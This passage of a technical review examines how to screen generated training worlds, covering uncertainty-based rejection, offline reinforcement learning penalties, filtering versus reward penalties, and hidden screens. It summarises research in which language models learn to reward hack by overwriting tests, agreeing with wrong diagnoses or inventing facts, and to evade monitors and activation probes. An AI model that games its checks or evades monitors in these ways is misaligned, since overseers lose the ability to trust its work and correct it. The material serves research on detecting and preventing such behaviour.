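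Another inexpensive design puts a fast classifier in front of a language-model judge, in the hope that the two make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two classifiers that return probabilities over fixed answers without generating text. The language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. On the errors that one classifier, Jev, made with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing only the uncertain cases to the language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds set in hindsight.

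## Rejecting generated worlds when the classifier is uncertain

A developer can discard worlds the classifier is uncertain about instead of passing them to a second judge. This helps only if the classifier tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from robot learning, where the uncertainty is usually the world model's rather than a classifier's, and the generator stays fixed while an agent trains. These experiments show how well uncertainty picks out bad worlds, but not what happens once somebody tunes the generator to pass the classifier.

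### Coverage and selective risk

The developer first computes an uncertainty score u(x) for every world *x* that the classifier accepts. The simplest score uses the classifier's own output, since an acceptance with probability 0.55 is more doubtful than one with probability 0.99. Next, the developer picks a threshold τ, using worlds that somebody has already checked. The agent then trains only on worlds whose score does not exceed the threshold:

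g(x) = 1 if u(x) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Research on selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer, describes such rules with two quantities, which *SelectiveNet* (2019) sets out. *Coverage* is the share of cases kept, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. Let ℓ(x) be 1 for a faulty world and 0 for a sound one, and let E stand for the average over all worlds that the classifier accepts. Then:

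Coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

Selective risk: R = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / φ

Accepting a world is an error exactly when the world is faulty, so the selective risk is the fraction of worlds reaching the agent that are faulty.

Suppose the classifier accepts ten worlds, and the developer ranks them from least to most uncertain. The seventh and the tenth are faulty. Keeping all ten gives a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 20%. Discarding the tenth lowers the risk to one in nine, or 11%. Discarding the next two, both sound, raises it to one in seven, or 14%. Discarding the seventh as well lowers the risk to zero and the coverage to 60%. A stricter threshold always reduces coverage, but it reduces the risk only if the worlds it removes are faulty more often than the ones it keeps.

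*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to set the threshold. The developer can fix the highest tolerable risk and keep as many cases as possible, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimize the risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) offers a guarantee for the first way. According to *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022), the 2017 method puts a threshold on the classifier's highest class probability so that the error rate on the kept cases stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Tuning the generator changes that distribution, so a threshold set for the original generator may not keep the error rate below the limit after tuning.

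### What each source of uncertainty can detect

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by limited data from randomness in the environment. A rejection rule should respond only to the first kind, since a world with a fair die in it is unpredictable but may still be sound.

Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to measure how scarce the data is. Models trained on the same records tend to agree where records are plentiful and differ where they have to extrapolate. But disagreement does not reveal an error that all members share, as the proof by Afrin and Shihab implies.

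Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. The developer can leave it on afterwards, repeat the same prediction, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty score. This avoids training extra networks, but every repetition uses the same learned weights, so a mistake learned from the data will probably appear in most of them. The score also depends on the dropout rate, which has nothing to do with the world being screened. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried both dropout and an ensemble on world models of simulated robots and preferred the ensemble. With dropout, the threshold they calibrated rose from 0.08 to 0.38 as they raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8, and their truncation rule clearly responded to changes in the model's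 uncertainty only at 0.8.

A third option is to measure how far a world lies from the classifier's training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a distance from a learned model's internal representation and lowers the agent's reward as that distance grows. Distance can flag an unfamiliar world even when every member of an ensemble makes the same error on it, but it can't flag a fault that is common in the training data, such as slipping grasps that annotators regularly labelled as successes. A world with the wrong friction will also look familiar if the representation ignores friction.

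The remaining source of uncertainty estimates applies only to generators that start from random noise, as most video models do. The developer generates the same rollout again with different noise and compares the results. One of Hansen and Wang's detectors does this by measuring how much the predicted next step varies across noise draws for the same past and action. On 9,000 held-out clips, all three of their detectors had rank correlations of about 0.80, in magnitude, with rollout quality. The raw scores also rose with the amount of motion in a scene, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the typical motion. Without that correction, a rejection rule would discard busy scenes first and keep nearly static ones, which Li and colleagues found among the faulty videos with high scores.

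Regeneration detects errors that vary with the noise but misses those the model makes every time. If the video model in *MiraBench* shows a clean lift of the milk carton under every noise draw, even though the instruction describes a failed lift, the repeated videos agree and the disagreement score is low.

### The origin of the rule in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience, without access to the real environment. A developer can use the records to learn a model of the environment and train the agent inside it. Two methods from 2020 used uncertainty to keep the agent from exploiting the model's errors, one with a threshold and the other with a penalty.

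Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained four models of the environment from different starting weights. For each state *s* and action *a*, they took the largest distance between any two of the models' predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a) ‖

"MOReL: Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning" trained an ensemble of models to predict a simulated robot's next state and measured how much their predictions disagreed. If the disagreement exceeded a threshold, the simulated agent moved to a state called HALT, which it could not leave and which carried a large negative reward. On three of the four simulated robots, an agent trained without this safeguard often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates. With the safeguard, the agent's learning curve was stable and nearly always rising.

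Kidambi and colleagues also worked out how much the caution reduces performance. The gap between the learned policy and the best possible one includes a term proportional to E[γ^T], where *T* is the number of steps before the best policy first enters an unknown state and γ is a discount factor below 1. The longer the best policy stays in known states, the smaller this term is. In the worst case, no method that learns only from the records can avoid a loss of this kind. The detector adds to the loss because it marks a state as unknown whenever the model's accuracy there is not guaranteed, even if the model happens to be right.

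Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the agent continue but lowered its reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The developer chooses λ. If u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and λ is large enough, the penalised return never exceeds the return in the real environment, so the agent cannot gain by exploiting the model. In practice nobody has such a u. Yu and colleagues used the largest noise that any model in an ensemble predicted for the next state, and they acknowledged that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that Yu and colleagues tried only this estimator, which measures randomness, and that later work tested others.

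The penalised agent scored higher on average than the same algorithm without the penalty in eleven of the twelve combinations of simulated robot and dataset in a standard benchmark. In the twelfth, a one-legged hopper with partly expert data, it scored 23.7 against 56.0, though the scores without the penalty varied widely between runs. Kidambi and colleagues reported a higher overall average for their threshold method, 64.4 against 36.6 for the penalty. But the penalty scored higher on all four datasets for one robot, and the two methods trained their agents with different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show whether the threshold or the penalty is better.

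Reward penalties and early termination are both still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the reward penalty with PPO. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined trajectory when it enters an unreliable region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a model with a HALT state.

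### Three systems from 2026

Recent robot systems apply the same idea to longer rollouts, and two of them apply it to generated video. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, discard an imagined success if it looks like a failure when generated again. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction.) Chen and colleagues keep every rollout but reduce the reward for dubious chunks of video. Zymla and colleagues cut rollouts short while training the world model itself, before any agent uses it.

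| Method | Treatment of an uncertain rollout | Result without the treatment | Result with it | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, world model with no data from the test tasks | Dropped if the second generation fails | 49.4% success | 52.3% success | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, world model with ten demonstrations per suite | Same | 54.5% success | 57.1% success | Not reported |
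| Chen and colleagues | Reward reduced | 60.9% success | 63.7% success | None |
| Zymla and colleagues | Cut off at a threshold | 0.314 prediction error | 0.288 prediction error | 72% fewer rollout steps to match the fixed-length model |

Both sets of success rates come from the LIBERO robot benchmark, but from different task suites and world models, so they are not comparable.

In Wang and colleagues' system, a general-purpose vision-language model classifies each imagined video as showing the robot succeeding or failing. If the video is classified as a success, the world model replays the same actions with fresh noise, and the rollout is flagged if the new video isn't also classified as a success. A false success that appears under 30% of noise draws therefore passes the check only 30% of the time, but one that appears under 95% of them passes 95% of the time, as often as a true success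 might. A flagged rollout has no influence on the policy update, and if more than two rollouts in a group of eight are flagged, the whole group is discarded. Only apparent successes need a second generation, so the check increased the world model's running time by a factor of only about 1.3.

The average gains of 2.9 and 2.6 points are modest. Each average comes from 2,000 test episodes, which alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, before any variation between training runs. Still, the check helped in all eight pairings of task suite and world model. It helped most on the suite with the longest tasks, by 5.0 and 5.8 points, which is expected if errors build up along a rollout. It helped little where the judge was unreliable, because a second check mostly repeats the judge's mistakes. On one suite, only 61% of the judge's success verdicts on real rollouts were correct,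 and the check added 0.2 points with the better world model.

Chen and colleagues trained their scorer to predict how far generated video departs from real recordings in appearance, depth and motion, with an image-quality measure added. The reward *R* for a chunk of video with unreliability score *H* becomes

R̂ = (1 − α · H) · R

On 50 chunks labelled by hand, the scorer ranked a hallucinated chunk as more suspect than a sound one 94% of the time, with a confidence interval of 86% to 99%. Ranking by poor image quality alone did so 31% of the time, worse than guessing, because the hallucinated chunks tended to look better. A screen that rewards image quality could therefore favour faulty worlds.

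The comparison system at 60.9% was Jiang and colleagues' method without its updates to the world model. The reduced reward raised success by 8.0 points on one suite and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. These results used α = 0.3, at which even a chunk with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward. On the third suite, where hallucinations built up more, α = 1 gave a success rate of 66.2%, higher than with no reduction. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing the reward too much wastes experience that is still useful despite visual flaws, so the developer has to tune α for each kind of task.

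Zymla and colleagues trained a world model of a four-legged robot to predict up to 32 steps ahead. They ran each batch of rollouts for at least four steps, then stopped it once the disagreement among five prediction heads passed a threshold. The rollouts grew longer as the model improved. The 72% figure measures saved computation, so it is weak evidence of how many worlds a screen with the same threshold would reject.

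In a further test, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from a run with the threshold, then trained another model with the same lengths but no uncertainty estimate, and it was equally accurate. The benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them later. The uncertainty estimate was useful for finding a good schedule automatically, but the experiment does not show that it can distinguish reliable rollouts from unreliable ones.

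### The rule in the running example

Suppose an uncertainty rule rejects 15% of the sound worlds that the running example's classifier accepts, and 40% of the obvious faults. The rule's effect depends on how confident the classifier is about worlds in its blind spot, as the counts below show per 1,000 generated worlds.

| Rule | Sound worlds kept | Obvious faults kept | Blind-spot worlds kept | Coverage | Faulty share | Yield |
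|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty rule | 720 | 9 | 20 | 100% | 3.8% | 0.72 |
| Rejects 60% of blind-spot worlds | 612 | 5 | 8 | 84% | 2.1% | 0.61 |
| Rejects no blind-spot worlds | 612 | 5 | 20 | 85% | 4.0% | 0.61 |

The rule cuts the faulty share by nearly half if the classifier is uncertain about most blind-spot worlds, but raises it slightly if the classifier is confident about them. In both cases the developer loses the same 108 sound worlds, and the generator would have to produce about 18% more worlds to replace them. Coverage is almost the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one applies.

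With these numbers, the rule only has to reject more than 4% of the blind-spot worlds to lower the faulty share on a single pass. At exactly 4%, the developer discards 15% of the sound worlds without lowering the faulty share. The higher rejection rate also increases the selection pressure when the developer retrains the generator on the remaining worlds.

### Unfamiliar worlds are rejected first

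The 15% of sound worlds that the rule rejects are more likely to be unlike the worlds the classifier was trained on, because those are the ones it is most uncertain about. The agent may have most to learn from many of these unfamiliar worlds. Suppose 72 of the 720 accepted sound worlds are unfamiliar. If the rule rejects 90% of these and 6.7% of the rest, it still rejects 15% overall. Yield falls from 0.72 to 0.61 as before, so a developer who tracked only yield would not notice that unfamiliar worlds had dropped from 10% of the sound worlds to about 1%.

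Hansen and Wang's work suggests that uncertain regions are valuable. They used one of their detectors to steer data collection toward places where the world model was likely to hallucinate, and gathered 50 real trajectories for each of ten new tasks. Planning with the world model fine-tuned on these trajectories scored an average of 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.228 when the trajectories came from random actions and 0.362 when they came from expert policies or human players. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

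But the new trajectories were real, whereas the model's imagined version of an unfamiliar situation may be wrong in just the way the detector predicts, and an agent that trained on it would learn the error. A high uncertainty score is therefore a better reason to check a world than to train on it unchecked. The developer could send a sample of the rejected worlds to a person or a trusted simulator and return the sound ones to the training set. The developer could also use the sample to estimate how many sound worlds the rule is discarding.

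In principle, a penalty loses less novelty than a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas a threshold would end the episode. To test the penalty, they trained an agent on records of a simulated animal running and rewarded it for jumping as well. The penalised agent scored 4,017, more than twice the 1,809 of the best recorded trajectory. Without a penalty, the agent averaged 2,971, so the penalty helped even on a task that required behaviour outside the data. The equivalent for generated worlds is to give uncertain worlds less weight in training, as Chen and colleagues do with rewards.

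### Can a generator learn to make the classifier confident?

None of these studies tuned a generator against an uncertainty rule, but the running example shows how a generator could exploit one without being rewarded for confidence. In the favourable case, the rule rejects 60% of the blind-spot worlds that the classifier accepts. If that 60% were random, retraining the generator on the kept worlds would quickly make blind-spot worlds less common, since each round would multiply the ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds by 0.396 / 0.765, or about 0.52.

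More plausibly, the classifier is consistently uncertain about some kinds of blind-spot world and confident about others. The confident kinds make up 0.8% of the generator's original output. If the same pattern holds for sound worlds, and the kinds the rule keeps make up 68% of the original output, the first round of retraining eliminates all the uncertain kinds, both sound and faulty. After that, the rule has nothing left to reject, and the ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, as it did without the rule. The ratio starts at 0.012 instead of 0.025, which delays the drift by about eight rounds. After 50 rounds, 60% of the kept worlds are faulty, compared with 76% without the rule.

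Penalizing uncertainty in the reward trains a model more directly to avoid it. Zymla and colleagues trained a policy for the four-legged robot inside their finished world model, with penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward and visited states with higher uncertainty. Stronger penalties moved it toward states with low uncertainty, and its imagined reward fell closer to what it earned in the simulator. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty similarly kept disagreement among reward models low during training. Avoiding uncertainty helped in both cases because predictions were mostly accurate where uncertainty was low.

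A generator that learned to avoid rejection for uncertainty could make familiar, sound worlds, or faulty ones that the classifier confidently accepts. The second is a real possibility, since Eisenstein and colleagues found failures that every member of an ensemble rewarded. Adding a distance measure would help against faulty worlds far from the training data, but it would further increase the number of unfamiliar worlds rejected.

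The check with a second noise draw can fail if the developer is tuning the generator, because it measures that generator's variability. A generator that learned to produce the same false success from every noise draw would always pass. Wang and colleagues kept their world model frozen while the robot policy trained, so this could not happen in their experiments. A developer who tunes the generator could run the second generation on an untuned copy. This would catch false successes that tuning had made consistent, but not those that the untuned copy also produces every time.

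## Rewarding the generator for passing, or only filtering what it makes

A developer can put the screen's result into the generator's reward, use it to choose which worlds the generator trains on, or use it only to choose which worlds reach the agent. These options differ in how much the generator learns about the screen. The best comparison comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning under a monitor. Another study, the closest published case to a generator of worlds, trained a task generator against a learned classifier.

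### How much each use of a verdict teaches

The generator learns the most about the screen from a graded penalty. The developer subtracts an amount proportional to the screen's score from the generator's reward, so lowering any world's score raises the reward, even if that world would have passed anyway. A pass/fail penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every rejected world, so changes that leave a world on the same side of the threshold don't affect the penalty. If the developer instead drops rejected worlds from the training update, nothing directly lowers their probability. If the developer only filters the output and never retrains the generator, it learns nothing about the screen.

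The coding experiments described below illustrate the difference. A language model earned 3.0 points if its program passed all the tests and 0.5 if it compiled, and the model could cheat by overwriting the tests. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. As an invented example, suppose it samples four answers and a monitor scores them 0.1 (correct), 0.3 (a hack it misses), 0.8 (a hack it catches) and 0.1 (wrong). The threshold is 0.5 and the full penalty is 3.0. The table gives each answer's reward relative to the average, leaving out GRPO's final rescaling.

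| Use of the verdict | Correct answer | Missed hack | Caught hack | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Rejected answers dropped | +1.0 | +1.0 | no update | −2.0 |
| Pass/fail penalty | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Graded penalty | +1.4 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −1.6 |

The pass/fail penalty puts the two hacks 3.0 points apart only because the monitor missed one of them, which directly rewards evasion. Dropping the caught hack removes that contrast, but still reinforces the missed hack as strongly as the correct answer. The graded penalty separates the missed hack from the correct answer here because the monitor rated the hack slightly suspicious. But it also rewards making any answer, including the correct one, look less suspicious.

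### Why training on accepted worlds still teaches

Filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning on the best ones is itself a common training method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it rejection sampling and lists Llama 2 Chat among the models trained with it.

The mathematics shows why leaving out the rejected worlds still rewards the generator for passing. Let π(x) be the generator's probability of producing world *x*, and let a(x) be 1 if the screen accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the developer uses acceptance as the reward, training follows the gradient of the average acceptance rate *A*:

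∇A = E[ a(x) · ∇ ln π(x) ]

If the developer instead fits the generator to its accepted worlds, using the standard loss given in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), training follows the average of ∇ ln π(x) over those worlds:

E[ a(x) · ∇ ln π(x) ] / A

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size, as long as the accepted worlds came from the current generator. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves a more general result: reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward is equivalent to alternating between filtering and refitting. One practical difference is that a model trained on a fixed, filtered batch from the original model can overfit that batch, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples from the updated model.

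The case in the table differs slightly because GRPO compares the remaining answers with one another. If they all earn the same reward, there is no update. The screen determines which high-scoring answers get reinforced, and these include the faulty ones it misses.

Filtering without retraining also changes what the agent sees. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates an old result about rejection sampling. If a world with reward r(x) survives with probability exp[(r(x) − r_max)/α], where r_max is the highest possible reward, the survivors follow exactly the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight α. A strict enough filter can therefore favour worlds in the classifier's blind spots as much as a tuned generator would. But each new batch comes from the original generator, so the effect does not build up.

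### Repeated rounds and fresh data

When the developer does retrain, the effect accumulates, as in the running example. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a model that trains repeatedly on selected samples of its own output. The expected reward rises from round to round, its variance shrinks to zero, and the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward. When a screen selects the samples, the reward is the chance of passing it.

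Adding fresh real data limits the damage. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a simple language model that retrains on a mixture of real data and its own output, with no biased screen on that output. With training sets of a fixed size *n* and no fresh data, the squared estimation error eventually reaches *n* times its initial level. When the training sets are large and 10% of each is fresh real data, the error levels off at about 5.3 times its initial level.

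A similar calculation for the running example shows how much fresh data it takes to offset a blind spot. Suppose a fraction *f* of every training set consists of worlds that somebody has independently confirmed to be sound, and the rest are worlds the screen accepted. Once the obviously faulty worlds have gone, the blind-spot share shrinks whenever

(1 − f) · 0.99 < 0.90

This requires *f* to exceed one eleventh, or about 9%. At 5%, the drift slows but continues until 45% of the generator's training worlds come from the blind spot.

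### Penalties and dropping compared

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda compare ways to use a monitor in the same training set-up. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO in three environments, each with a way to cheat. In a coding environment, the model could overwrite the tests. In a medical chat, it could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When writing biographies, it could invent facts to raise its score for detail. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

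One kind of monitor was an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model processes a response. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the response itself. On coding responses collected before the monitored runs, the main probe was 76% accurate and caught 51% of hacks, while the main judge was 86% accurate and caught 67%. Neither gave much protection when it triggered a pass/fail penalty during training, as most coding runs still ended in reward hacking.

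Wong and colleagues then varied the form and size of the penalty and the monitor's threshold. They measured the strength of the signal over the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged:

signal strength = average of |penalty| / (format reward + correctness reward)

A stronger signal was correlated with less reward hacking (r = −0.65). Weak penalties failed because the model could still gain reward overall by hacking, even when the monitor caught some of the hacks, so it did not need to learn to evade the monitor.

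Strong penalties increased the risk of evasion. A model can evade a probe by choosing responses that the probe already misjudges, or by changing its internal activations so that the same response gets a lower score. To isolate the second effect, Wong and colleagues also passed each response through the original model and compared the two probe scores. Under the penalty, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors. Its activations shifted later, once hacking was already the dominant behaviour, and mostly around the layer that the probe read. Stronger penalties were weakly correlated with larger shifts (r = −0.24, where a more negative shift means more evasion).

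In the strongest setting, the penalty was graded and had twice the weight of the correctness reward. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced useless responses that the monitor did not flag. Avoiding the average penalty was worth almost as much reward as writing a correct program. A generator under a heavy graded penalty could similarly produce worlds that pass every screen but from which an agent learns nothing.

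With probes, dropping flagged responses eliminated the shift in the model's activations, but the model still learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe already had. Dropping brought no benefit with judges. Most screens for generated worlds are like judges in that they examine the world and don't read the generator's activations, so the main advantage of dropping would not apply to them.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful hack from the coding updates, hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. They counted a program as a hack only if it overwrote the tests *and* failed the real ones, so correct programs that overwrote the tests stayed in training, as did failed attempts at hacking. Training therefore reinforced overwriting the tests, and nothing penalised doing so in place of solving the problem. Similarly, a generator might learn to make nearly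 static videos from the good examples that stay in training, even if the screen drops every faulty one.

A penalty can also weaken a monitor when the model does nothing wrong. In one run, a very sensitive probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all mistakenly. The model learned to avoid the flags and never hacked. Afterwards, the probe caught only 48% of a separate set of hacks, down from 89%. A developer who looked only at the model's responses would not have noticed this drop.

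An earlier benchmark by the same researchers also compared penalties and dropping, using a similar coding loophole, three seeds and 200 training steps instead of 400. With perfect labels, the hacking rate stayed near zero under penalties and reached 0.9% under dropping. Across all the monitors, four runs with dropping and one with penalties ended with hacking rates above 20%. At equal monitor accuracy, dropping preserved 2.3 percentage points more coding ability. Dropping with perfect labels looked considerably less safe in the later paper, perhaps because its runs were longer and more numerous.

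Probe penalties prevented hacking in the earlier benchmark but mostly failed in the later one. The probes' training data may explain the difference. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the loophole it guarded against, and the later one on other kinds of deception. When Wong and colleagues later trained a probe on hacks from their own coding runs, it also suppressed hacking, though the model's activations still shifted on new seeds.

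### What a better monitor costs

For the other two environments, Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and, with the probe, dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. In medical chat, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, back to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, it fell by 86.2 points with the improved judge but only 9 with the probe.

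The extra sensitivity produced many false alarms. On validation data, the improved probe for medical chat flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of other responses. Dropping flagged responses at that rate would discard almost half of the good training data, yet the trained model's performance fell by only 1.2 points. Losing a similar share of good worlds might be acceptable if worlds take little compute to make.

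Easier problems reduce hacking because honest solutions then earn more reward. Without a monitor, all the coding runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. The equivalent for a world generator would be to make sound worlds easier to produce, for example by asking for shorter or simpler scenes. The generator would then gain less from exploiting the classifier's blind spots, though the agent could also have less to learn.

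### Monitors with random errors

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. To find out why, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors for the coding environment that gave the true labels with a random share flipped. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

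The rewards explain part of this result. Let *p* be the accuracy of a monitor with random errors, and let the penalty be 3.0. A hack always earns the 3.5 points for compiling and passing, minus the penalty when the monitor catches it. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking broke out, and it incurs the penalty whenever the monitor makes a mistake:

Hack: 3.5 − 3.0p

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 3.0 × 0.35 − 3.0(1 − p)

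At 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt 1.25. The average rewards are equal at 82.5%. At 70%, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65, so random errors alone do not make hacking unprofitable. Doubling the penalty, still at 70%, would make the honest attempt score higher again, at −0.25 compared with −0.7 for a hack.

Real monitors also miss some kinds of hack more often than others. A monitor with random errors catches every kind equally often, so the model gains nothing by switching kinds. Suppose instead that hacks come in ten equally common kinds, and a monitor always catches nine and never catches the tenth. It also catches 90% of hacks at the start, but the tenth kind earns the full 3.5 points every time. Reinforcement learning makes that kind more common, so the monitor catches a smaller share of hacks as training continues.

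The same holds for a screen. The screen in the running example classifies 89% of the original worlds correctly, yet retraining eventually fills the set of worlds it accepts with faulty ones. A screen that was right 70% of the time and made its errors at random would accept 70% of sound worlds and 30% of every kind of faulty world. Each round of retraining would multiply the ratio of faulty to sound worlds by 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. After five rounds, fewer than one in 200 generated worlds would be faulty, but the screen would keep discarding 30% of the sound ones.

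Nobody can build such a screen without already knowing which worlds are sound. Adding random mistakes to a real screen doesn't help much either. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that a filter that keeps a random half of the data leaves the mixture unchanged. If a developer flipped 10% of the running example's verdicts at random, blind-spot worlds would still pass more often than sound ones, and the drift factor would fall only from 1.10 to 1.09.

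A developer can test whether a classifier stays accurate under optimisation. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that had performed similarly before training. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, although evasion learned against one judge partly worked on the others. The trained model solved 19.4% of the coding problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

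### A task generator trained against a probe

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues trained generators of mathematics problems, code puzzles and software bugs. They counted a task as useful if the *solver*, a separate language model, solved it sometimes but not too often. For mathematics and code puzzles, the solver had to succeed in one to three of eight attempts. For software bugs, it had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in up to three attempts.

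They ran the solver once on a large set of generated tasks, then trained a probe to predict which ones were useful. During reinforcement learning, a task that failed a basic validity check received a fixed penalty, and a valid task received the probe's raw score as a graded reward. The probe read activations from a frozen copy of the original generator, so the generator could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to produce tasks that the probe misjudged, and the probes made many mistakes. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on useful and useless tasks, was only 59% to 66%, where chance is 50%.

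Even so, the proportion of useful tasks rose in every domain.

| Domain and solver | Useful tasks before | Useful tasks after |
|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, 3-billion-parameter solver | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter solver | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software bugs, repositories used in training | 21.8% | 26.6% |
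| Software bugs, new repositories | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The software results come from a single training run, and the others are averages over several seeds. For code puzzles with the smaller solver, Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator on the solver's actual results. Only 14.0% of that generator's tasks were useful, and it needed 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 to train the probe.

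If useless tasks count as faulty, there was no overall exploitation in these runs. Among valid code puzzles for the smaller solver, the useless share fell from about 85% to 78%. But training lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and the mix of tasks showed signs of overoptimisation. The most common topic grew from 32% to 74% of the code puzzles for that solver, as sorting and ordering tasks took over. In software, bugs that the solver never fixed rose from 17% to 55% of the total on the training repositories and from 18% to 61% on new ones. Very easy bugs decreased by more than overly hard ones increased. The probe had evidently learned to reject easy bugs better than impossible ones.

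Wolf and colleagues tried two remedies on code puzzles, one of which was to use the lower of two probes' scores. With the smaller solver, this reduced the top topic's share only from 74% to 69%, and useful tasks fell from 20.0% to 17.3%. With the larger solver, the topic's share fell from 67% to 54%.

The other remedy was to update the screening between training runs, since the probe stayed fixed during each run. Wolf and colleagues collected valid tasks that the probe had rated useful but that the solver's results showed were not. They used these false positives, along with tasks from the overrepresented topic, as negative examples for a second probe. They then trained the generator again on the lower of the two probes' scores. In the better of two variants, 15.3% of tasks were useful and the top topic's share was 32%, almost the same as before any training. Each variant had only one seed,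 so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

When Wolf and colleagues used the second probe without the original, the generator switched from the old topic to very easy string-manipulation tasks. Almost all of them (99.7%) passed the validity check, but only 1.8% were useful, compared with 10.1% for the untrained generator. The solver got 88.6% of them right on every attempt. This counts as full exploitation because the useless share of valid tasks rose from about 85% to 98%. A classifier trained mainly to recognise the last set of mistakes can have a large new blind spot, so a developer who updates a screen this way should keep using the old one too.

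## Hidden screens and how often they may be consulted

A developer can train the generator against one classifier and hold back a second, called a *hidden screen*, whose verdicts are kept out of the generator's training signal. These verdicts are useful only if the developer acts on them, and those actions can carry information back to the generator. Worlds that fool the first classifier may also fool the second. The evidence on both problems comes from machine-learning competitions and from language models trained against judges and monitors, not from generated worlds.

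### Auditing, filtering and choosing checkpoints

The most cautious way to use the hidden screen is only as an audit, in which the developer runs it on a sample of the worlds that the ordinary screen accepted and records how many it rejects. Less cautiously, the developer can let the hidden screen discard worlds, or use it to choose which checkpoint of the generator to keep.

Discarding worlds may reveal the hidden screen's verdicts to the generator, depending on what the generator later trains on. In the running example, suppose the hidden screen is the second classifier from the discussion of ensembles, which matches the first except that it accepts only 20% of the worlds in the first one's blind spot. Suppose also that its misses are consistent, so it always accepts one-fifth of the *kinds* of world in the blind spot and always rejects the rest. The developer then retrains the generator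 20 times on accepted worlds. The last column gives, of the worlds the first classifier accepts, the share that the hidden screen rejects.

| Use of the hidden screen | Faulty share of the agent's worlds at the start | Faulty share after 20 rounds | Yield after 20 rounds | Hidden screen's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 3.8% | 15.6% | 0.77 | 12.9% → 20.9% |
| Filters the agent's worlds, but not the generator's training data | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.69 | 12.9% → 20.9% |
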